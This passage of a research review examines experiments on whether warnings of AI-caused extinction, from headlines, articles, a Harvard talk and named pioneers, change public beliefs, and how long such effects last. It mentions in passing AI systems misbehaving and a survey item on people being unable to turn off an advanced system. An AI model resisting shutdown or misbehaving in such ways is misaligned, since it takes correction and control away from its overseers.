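A correction for multiple tests raises each P value to allow for the number of tests. The simplest kind multiplies the P value by that number, which would turn 0.04 into 0.96. Hoes and Gilardi used a milder correction that turned it into 0.25, which is still too high for the result on the ten-point scale to count as good evidence by itself. The headlines may still have had an effect on that scale, since the uncorrected P value implies a 95% range for the true effect of roughly 0 to 0.6 points.

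The results on the two scales are also closer than they seem. A rise of 0.25 is about 6% of the distance from the bottom to the top of the five-point scale, and 0.31 is about 3% on the ten-point scale. But the upper end of the range for the ten-point result, 0.6, is about 7%. The evidence for a small effect is therefore fairly strong, because the effect appeared on the same scale in both February and June, and the weaker result doesn't contradict it.

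A quarter of a point is a small change. The average would rise by that much if one reader in four moved up a single step and nobody else changed, or if one in 16 jumped from the lowest rating to the highest. The average alone therefore doesn't show how many readers changed their ratings or by how much.

It is less clear that the headlines changed belief. Hoes and Gilardi write that the headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks, but the evidence in their main text comes from the capability question. The main text gives no effect on the perceived likelihood of existential harm, although they asked about it in both May and June. They have published their data, so anyone can calculate that effect. Answers to the two questions could easily differ, because a reader might learn from a headline that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, and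 still expect governments to prevent one. The likelihood question also covers only the next ten years, so it would miss people who came to expect extinction in thirty.

### Did the headlines distract people from other harms?

Participants rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and thought existential harm less likely, even when they had just read five headlines about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The three questions were about capability, likelihood and impact rather than worry, but this reading is reasonable and fits the low ranking of AI extinction in polls that ask people to name dangers themselves.

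Participants rated the impact of existential harm, if it happened, about as high as that of immediate harm. A catastrophe for humanity would presumably matter more than biased software, so some participants probably gave lower ratings to outcomes they didn't expect. If so, they didn't treat the three questions as separately as Hoes and Gilardi intended.

The best evidence for distraction comes from May, when the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, a result that narrowly missed the significance threshold after correction. But in June, with more participants, the difference was slightly positive. No other result in the table suggests distraction, and in February the headlines about existential threats clearly made people rate AI as *more* capable of immediate harm.

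That February result also suggests that part of the 0.28 rise in ratings of existential harm may be a general reaction against AI, since headlines about catastrophe may make AI seem more dangerous in every way. In both February and June, ratings of immediate harm rose at least about half as much as ratings of existential harm on the five-point scale. So perhaps half of the effect was specific to the danger that people had read about, though the two sets of statements differ too much for an exact split.

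In the experiment, a warning about one danger also affected ratings of others. American worries about extinction, deepfakes and jobs have tended to rise and fall together in polls, which suggests that something broader than extinction warnings lay behind them. The spillover weakens that argument because the warnings could have caused some of the shared movement, but it was small and didn't clearly recur in June.

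### What the headlines leave out

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three sets would have a similar tone and differ only in content. This makes the comparison between groups fairer, but reading five short texts in one newspaper's style is a poor substitute for watching Hinton on television for thirteen minutes. The experiments also didn't vary who gave the warning, so they can't show whether its effect depends on the source.

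Participants answered straight after reading, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which would exaggerate the effect. The experiments could just as plausibly have understated the effect, because by February 2024 anyone who followed the news, including people in the control group, had already had nearly a year of extinction warnings. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who may have made up their minds in 2023, and the first warning someone hears may well affect them more than later ones.

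### Whole articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory tested longer and more realistic material in April 2023, when the subject was newer to most people. It recruited 350 Americans through Prolific and gave each group of 50 a different news article or video. Before and after reading or watching it, participants listed three likely causes of human extinction, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

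| Article or video | Change in average estimated chance of extinction from AI | Change in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI to be shut down | +11 points | +1.3 |
| CNN, video with Stuart Russell | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, video with Gary Marcus | +9 | +1.3 |
| *The Economist*, "How to stop AI going rogue" | +8 | +1.5 |
| Fox News, video of the White House's response | +8 | +0.7 |
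| *Time*, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | +4 | +0.9 |

These changes look much larger than those in the headline experiments. A rise of 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 10 is 13% of the scale, about twice the share Hoes and Gilardi found on their five-point scale. This may be partly because articles and videos have room for an argument. But the Observatory had no control group, so its figures also include any change caused by asking people the same questions twice.

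Participants could also easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for, because they listed three causes of extinction, read an article about AI causing extinction, and then answered the same question again. Depending on the item, between about 30% and 52% of participants ranked AI higher the second time. Only 12% had named AI beforehand, so nearly everyone had room to move it up, but in most groups more than half did not.

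With 50 people in each group, most of the differences between items are too small to trust. Even a gap between 30% and 50% is barely convincing, because its margin of error is about 19 points. The article on the AI "godfather", evidently Hinton, had one of the smallest effects, but the Observatory's test can't separate Hinton's effect from that of the article or Fox News.

A more recent study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it. To check that a text could change people's views at all, the researchers also gave one small group a longer set of warnings, taken from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. This group had 97 people after the researchers excluded those who did badly on a reading test.

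These readers became more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they did not. It was about 147,000 for societal impact, which is overwhelming evidence, and 37 for confidence in safety testing. The testing result is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, which may explain some of the fall.

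The result was inconclusive for the question of whether humans might lose control of AI, which was the closest to what Hinton and Bengio warn about. One item was about whether people might be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced system. A group of 97 could easily be too small to show a modest change, and here too the questions differed before and after. Still, the texts clearly made people more negative about AI but did not clearly convince them of the danger. Expectations about AI replacing human workers also stayed roughly the same, so any general reaction against AI did not extend to every belief about it.

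### How much do answers move anyway?

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, whatever they read in between. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows how much this can matter. The group, which researches the future of AI, asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. As a control, one of the eleven was only about how AI might contribute a lot to making music.

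In the main round of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate of the danger, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide between raising and lowering about 6% of the time. Excluding the control argument, which was about music, the average estimate rose 1.3 points from about 24%. Two of the real arguments did less to raise estimates than the control. AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, and some answers were baffling. One person rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

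The average rise in the AI Impacts survey was a fraction of what the Existential Risk Observatory found. This may be partly because a paragraph can convey less than a video, and partly because more people may have already heard the arguments by the time of the AI Impacts survey. The Observatory also had no control like the music argument, so its figures don't show how many participants would have raised their estimates after reading about something harmless.

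Counterarguments also made a large difference. In a first, much smaller round of 40 people, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Outside experiments, people often get a warning and a rebuttal together, since a journalist who quotes Hinton may well also quote LeCun. Experiments that show people only the warning may therefore overstate the effect of a typical news story, although 40 people are too few to say by how much.

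### An evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 combined a warning with objections and still left its audience more worried. Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares is not one of the AI pioneers, but he makes much the same case in starker terms.

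Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people in the hall. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints.

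The 20-point jump in the median overstates the change. The median is the middle person's answer, the 45th of 89, and it can only move by a whole range at a time. If the middle of the group was already near the 60% line, a handful of people crossing it would have been enough to cause the jump. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer as before, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

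Those who had heard less about the subject moved more.

| Had heard about AI extinction risk before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with everyone else. The most likely explanation is that people who knew the subject had already heard most of the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may also have got more out of the objections, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to support a conclusion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became very slightly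 more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but those data were also too weak to establish an effect.

Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had heard before it, which could have exaggerated the pattern. People who found the talk a revelation might have concluded that they had known little, while people who found it unconvincing might have felt that they had heard it all before.

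Kestin and Soares had no control group, but random changes of answer can't explain their result. If people had been changing their answers at random, about as many would have gone down as up, but 29 went up and six went down. The setting may have influenced some answers, though. Attendees had just spent an hour in a hall with a speaker who thinks humanity is in mortal danger, and then a survey asked whether they agreed. The answers were anonymous, which helps, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may still have felt pressure to give a higher figure. A control group, such as an audience at a different science talk answering the same questions before and after, would have shown how far people's answers move because of the setting.

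The audience was also very unlike the public. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, compared with 15% when Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction by 2100. Some of that gap comes from the audience's question, which included severe disempowerment and told people to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies. Most of the rest presumably comes from who chooses to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement, which left almost no room for an increase, though the share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%.

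The audience chose to attend, which could bias the result in either direction. People drawn to the subject may be easier to persuade, or they may already have been mostly persuaded. The newcomers, who most resemble the general public, changed their views most, which might suggest that the talk would have a larger effect on an ordinary audience. But there were only 15 of them, and they were self-selected too. Kestin and Soares could match before and after answers for only half the audience. Forty people answered before the event but not after, and if they left unimpressed, the real change was smaller.

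### How long does persuasion last?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have re-interviewed people days or weeks after they read or heard a warning about extinction from AI. The best guide is research on other subjects. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, brought together 18 experiments on topics such as capital punishment, the minimum wage and global warming. Participants read something, answered questions, and answered them again about ten days later. Coppock measured

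persistence = effect at the second interview ÷ effect at the first.

On average, about half of the effect remained. If the effect of AI warnings fades at the same rate, the quarter-point effect that Hoes and Gilardi found would have shrunk to about an eighth of a point within ten days.

Half of the effect remained ten days later, which is also evidence that people don't change their answers only to please researchers. The pressure to please is strongest just after reading and should have gone by then. Some people might instead have repeated the answers they remembered, so in some of the experiments Coppock changed the layout of the questions at the second interview. This made no real difference.

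Coppock also found that new information lasts longer than a change of emphasis. In his model, an answer is a weighted sum of the considerations a person has in mind:

answer = (weight₁ × consideration₁) + (weight₂ × consideration₂) + …

A message that only changes the emphasis makes people give more weight to something they already consider, and that effect soon fades. New information gives them another consideration, which they tend to keep. Hinton's explanation is new information to someone who has never thought about how a machine might escape human control, but another headline is mostly a reminder to someone who heard it all in 2023. If Coppock is right, newcomers should both change their views more, as they did at Harvard, and keep more of that change.

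Newspaper opinion articles are perhaps the closest match to a pioneer's public warning, since both make an argument at some length. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that five such articles moved readers' views by the equivalent of 10 to 20 percentage points, and that the effects lasted at least a month. However, the gap between readers and the control group closed by about half in the first ten days, then changed little up to day 30, according to the World Economic Forum (2018).

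Much less of the effect seems to last over longer periods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, then contacted 2,782 of them again, typically ten months later. The human persuaders' effect on opinion fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. At least 85% of the effect disappeared in both cases, even though a tailored conversation of around a quarter of an hour should persuade people more than a headline does.

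Because the effect of a warning can fade, polls taken months later would look much the same whether it had briefly persuaded many people or persuaded nobody. If a warning raised the national share of worried people by two points and the effect then halved, the rise would be one point after ten days. If it faded as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the rise would be 0.1 to 0.3 points after ten months, which no ordinary poll could detect. YouGov's poll of November 2023 found no rise in concern about extinction, but it was taken almost six months after the CAIS statement.

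The same reasoning applies to September 2026, when Public First interviewed people within a week of Coxon's resignation. Any effect should have been near its peak then. If the warnings raised Public First's 63% figure, part of that increase had probably disappeared by October.

The effect of a warning about AI could last longer than that of an argument about the minimum wage, because later events may remind people of the warning. Someone who heard Hinton in 2023 has since seen chatbots improve and read about AI systems misbehaving. None of these experiments tested repeated warnings, although most of the public has heard such warnings more than once.

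Reminders would also make a follow-up experiment harder to interpret. A gap between two groups can close because the people who saw the warning forget it, or because the control group hears it elsewhere. After a post as widely seen as Coxon's, many people in any American control group would have come across the warning within days, so the measured effect would shrink even if nobody had changed their mind back.

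## Does it matter that the warning comes from an AI pioneer?

Nobody knows yet, because no published experiment appears to have given people the same extinction warning with and without Hinton's or Bengio's name on it. In the closest test, which was about AI's energy use, crediting a text to a scientist rather than a news article made almost no difference. A pioneer may still be more convincing than a company head with a product to sell, but any advantage is probably small, and disagreement among the pioneers may reduce it.

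### Changing only the name

To measure a source effect, researchers write one warning and randomly change who appears to have given it. One group reads that the words are Geoffrey Hinton's, another that they come from an AI researcher, and another that they come from the head of an AI company. A fourth group sees no author at all. Everyone reads the same argument, so

source effect of Hinton's name = average answer with Hinton's name − average answer with no author.

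The other groups help to explain the result. If "an AI researcher" worked as well as Hinton's name, people would be responding to the profession rather than to Hinton. If the company head worked just as well, any insider might have the same effect.

Many participants may not know who Hinton is. Researchers could add that he won a Nobel Prize and left Google to speak freely, but those facts are also a reason to take the danger seriously, so adding them changes the warning's content as well as its source. Testing the name and the description separately would solve this, but it requires more groups of participants.

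Attributing an invented quote to Hinton would also mislead participants. Researchers could instead use the CAIS statement, which Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed. The researchers could truthfully tell one group that Hinton signed it and another that Altman did, and show both groups the same wording.

The main obstacle is the number of people such an experiment needs. For a yes-or-no question, the usual formula is

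people per version = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

where p is the share who say yes without the name and d is the difference that researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. With p at 50% and d at three percentage points, the answer is

2 × 0.25 × 7.85 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 4,360.

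Four versions would therefore need about 17,400 people, compared with 10,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined. Because the formula squares d, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

| People per version | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 4,360 | 3 points |
| 17,440 | 1.5 points |

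Even a three-point effect may be too much to expect. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known ways of arguing for action on climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four points, and none increased donations. A name at the top of a message would presumably add less than the whole message does, and detecting a one-point effect would take about 39,000 people per version.

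Researchers need fewer people if they ask each person for a numerical rating both before and after reading. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, detecting an effect of the same relative size takes only 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many people, or about 1,570 per version instead of 4,360. However, some people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

### Studies that change the speaker and the message together

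Most of the research compares different speakers making different arguments. The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven articles and videos and suggested that trusted outlets and well-known speakers may have made some of them more effective. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% for the Fox News article about an AI "godfather" and 62% for the Fox News video.

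Trust in the outlet can't fully explain the results, because two of the articles came from *Time* and one raised estimates of extinction risk far more than the other. They had different authors, but they also made different arguments, and the Observatory found that longer articles tended to do better. Some of the gap may also be chance.

Hou and colleagues tested a set of warnings that included an article about Hinton leaving Google. People who read it also read two other articles, and nobody read the same material without Hinton in it, so the study can't isolate his effect. The Harvard event can't isolate Soares's effect either, because the audience heard him and his arguments together.

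Hoes and Gilardi don't mention in their article whether any of their headlines, which are in an appendix, named an expert. Even if some did, the study couldn't isolate the effect of the name, because they never tested the same headline with a different name.

### Stuart Russell and the AI experts

One experiment did randomly assign a text by a leading researcher, but its readers were AI experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors of machine-learning papers, and about one in ten responded. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics. Each person read one of four passages:

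- *Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, which summarises the fear that people may fail to make AI pursue human goals
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a warning that is mostly about other technologies
- *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *Wired* news story about preventing malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention extinction and served as the baseline.

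Before and after reading, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four. Their beliefs shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *Wired* story produced similar responses.

The experiment was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each passage. With groups of that size, a comparison between two passages had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations, or roughly one point on a five-point scale. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments changed people's answers by a quarter of a point.

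Russell's passage may have done best because of who wrote it, or because it was better argued or less dramatic. Field reports that texts backed by an expert were generally received better than alarming scenarios or news stories, but each author's text was different. The result may also not apply to the public. Experts can judge an argument about AI for themselves, whereas most people have to rely more on who is making it, so the source could matter more to the public.

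### Which message do people choose?

Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages the public found compelling, not what people believed. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, with action such as signing a petition in mind.

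This best-worst method forces people to choose, which prevents them from giving everything a high rating. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

If people saw a message 100 times, picked it as the most compelling 15 times and as the least compelling 35 times, it would score −0.20. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in this test, so the scores should be fairly precise.

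Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction scored lowest. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. On jobs and children, messages that described a concrete risk did better than appeals to consensus. That is discouraging for campaigners who want to lead with "experts agree", but it doesn't show whether expert agreement makes an extinction warning more believable.

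The scores can't show whether anybody changed their mind, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not compare beliefs before and after the messages or include a group that saw none. The scores are also relative, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. A father who thinks Hinton is right about extinction might still choose the message about children, because he can imagine a petition about children's chatbots achieving something.

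A single message can also lower the score of a theme that has only three. Without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," the mental health theme would have scored about zero instead of well below. A better-worded extinction message might have scored higher too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

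### A scientist or a news article

The closest thing to a clean test of whether the source of a claim about AI matters concerns electricity and carbon emissions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI harms the environment, two read that it helps, and a control group read nothing. The texts in each pair were almost identical, but one credited a scientist or scientific study and the other a news article.

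Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how much each text shifted the average rating compared with the control group.

| Text | Credited to science | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |

The content changed the average by 20 to 30 points, while the messenger changed it by two at most. The messenger clearly mattered for only one outcome, whether people preferred a fridge with AI. Brodeur and colleagues measured about 14 outcomes for two kinds of text, so chance alone would produce one or two such results. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the content mattered but the messenger did not.

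This is evidence against a large effect of the word "scientist", but it is weaker evidence about Hinton. Readers may have seen little difference between a scientist and a news article that reports scientific findings, and neither text named anybody famous. Brodeur and colleagues also designed the experiment to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations, or about ten percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, so it could easily have missed a three-point effect of the source.

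The subject of a warning may also affect how much its source matters. The negative text contained specific figures, such as the estimate that using AI in every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. Readers can imagine someone checking that estimate, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in the same way, so they have more reason to ask who is making the forecast.

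The texts about environmental harm had nothing to do with extinction, but they also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Answers to polls that ask broadly about AI and humanity may therefore reflect news about data centres as well as the pioneers' warnings.

### When people learn that experts agree

Neri and Cozman argued in 2019, before the recent warnings, that experts significantly influence how the public sees AI's risks (cited in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, 2024). Most of the experimental evidence that expert opinion can change beliefs comes from other subjects, such as climate change.

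In that research, the message is usually that scientists agree. People first change their estimate of how many scientists hold a view, and then some move towards that view. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, gave psychology students information about scientific agreement on climate change and on the safety of genetically modified food. The information raised the students' estimates of agreement on both subjects, and the higher estimates in turn raised their own agreement with the scientists.

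Much of the effect usually disappears in the second step, from perceived agreement to the reader's own belief. For example, if a message raises a reader's estimate of scientific agreement by 20 points, and each of those points raises her own belief by a tenth of a point, her belief rises by only two points.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research, again by changing how much agreement people perceived. But those messages were about AI that benefits society, and they worked partly by giving people hope, so it is unclear whether similar messages would make people more worried about extinction.

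A larger problem is that AI experts don't agree about extinction as climate scientists do about the cause of global warming. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. A campaigner and a sceptic could each quote an accurate figure from it. The CAIS statement avoids this problem by listing names, but readers can't tell from a long list of signatories what share of the field agrees.

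Experiments may also overstate how much a message affects people outside the laboratory. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies public beliefs about science, questions whether experiments on consensus messages carry over to real debates, according to the Cultural Cognition Project. People in an experiment read one message on its own, but in ordinary life they also hear rival messages and may judge a claim by whether people on their own side accept it.

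### When the pioneers disagree

Anyone who believes Hinton because of his Turing Award has the same reason to believe LeCun, who shared it and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. Hinton's independent personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page also lists Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, among those who take the opposite view.

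LeCun is probably the kind of critic who can most weaken a warning, because he is an AI expert himself. Experiments on other scientific claims suggest that readers lose less trust in an expert when the critic has no expertise in the subject. When AI Impacts put objections below its arguments, more people lowered their estimates of the danger than raised them, but the objections didn't come from a named expert, so the result doesn't show what LeCun's name would add.

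People can still have good reason to worry when experts disagree. Someone who averaged Hinton's and LeCun's estimates would put the chance of extinction at about 25%, which is above the 15% that the median American gave when Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100. But many people probably don't average. They may instead conclude that nobody knows and keep the opinion they already had.

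The book's website treats the lack of agreement as a sign of an immature field and mostly recommends comparing the arguments on each side. That may be good advice, but readers who follow it would rely less on the scientists' names, which might give a pioneer's warning its advantage.

### Who gains from a warning?

A warning is more convincing when the person giving it would have had little reason to do so if the danger were not real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

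new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not).

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks a retired pioneer and a company head would each be 60% likely to warn of a real danger. If the danger were not real, the pioneer would be only 10% likely to warn of it, but the company head would be 40% likely, because a frightening product sounds powerful. The pioneer's warning multiplies her odds by 6 and raises her estimate to 24%. The same warning from the company head multiplies her odds by 1.5 and raises her estimate to about 7%.

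These numbers are invented, and few people reason so carefully, but the example shows why identical words could have very different effects and why Hinton's departure from Google might have made the warning more credible.

Suspicion of company heads is common. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* examines the argument that executives stir up fear of extinction to promote their products or delay regulation. Critics on the left popularised this argument, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have since made versions of it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls, found low to middling trust in technology companies and governments to manage AI well. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

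But people can distrust a company and still believe its warning. In Public First's poll that month, roughly twice as many Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were sincere as thought they were marketing. A company head who warns of extinction also risks stricter laws and frightened customers, so the warning isn't obviously in the company's interest. Fortune (2026) suggested that Amodei's repeated warnings might contribute to public distrust of AI. If so, some people may distrust AI because they believed him.

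ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that in surveys from 2023 to 2025, Americans were more suspicious of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worried that AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences. The label "AI scientist" may therefore carry less weight with the public than "scientist". But Hinton has publicly voiced much the same concern, which could set him apart from colleagues whom the public distrusts.

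The pioneers' warnings might even have contributed to that suspicion. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), which reports a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that messages about climate science also teach people about climate scientists. Similarly, someone who hears Hinton say that AI could kill everyone may learn that AI researchers have been building something dangerous. She might then worry more about AI and be less inclined to trust the next AI researcher she hears.

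### Getting heard at all

Fame may also help a warning reach more people, an effect that an experiment showing everyone the same warning would not measure. If Hinton's name doubled the audience, it would also double the warning's effect on national opinion, even if it didn't make the warning more persuasive.

Famous scientists may also influence people indirectly. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research, going back to the 1940s, which found that voters took their cues mainly from opinion leaders in their own communities. Someone who has never heard of Hinton may start to worry about AI after talking to a friend who watched an interview with him.

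Fame isn't necessary for a large audience, though. Jacob Coxon was far less well known than Hinton and still found one in September 2026.
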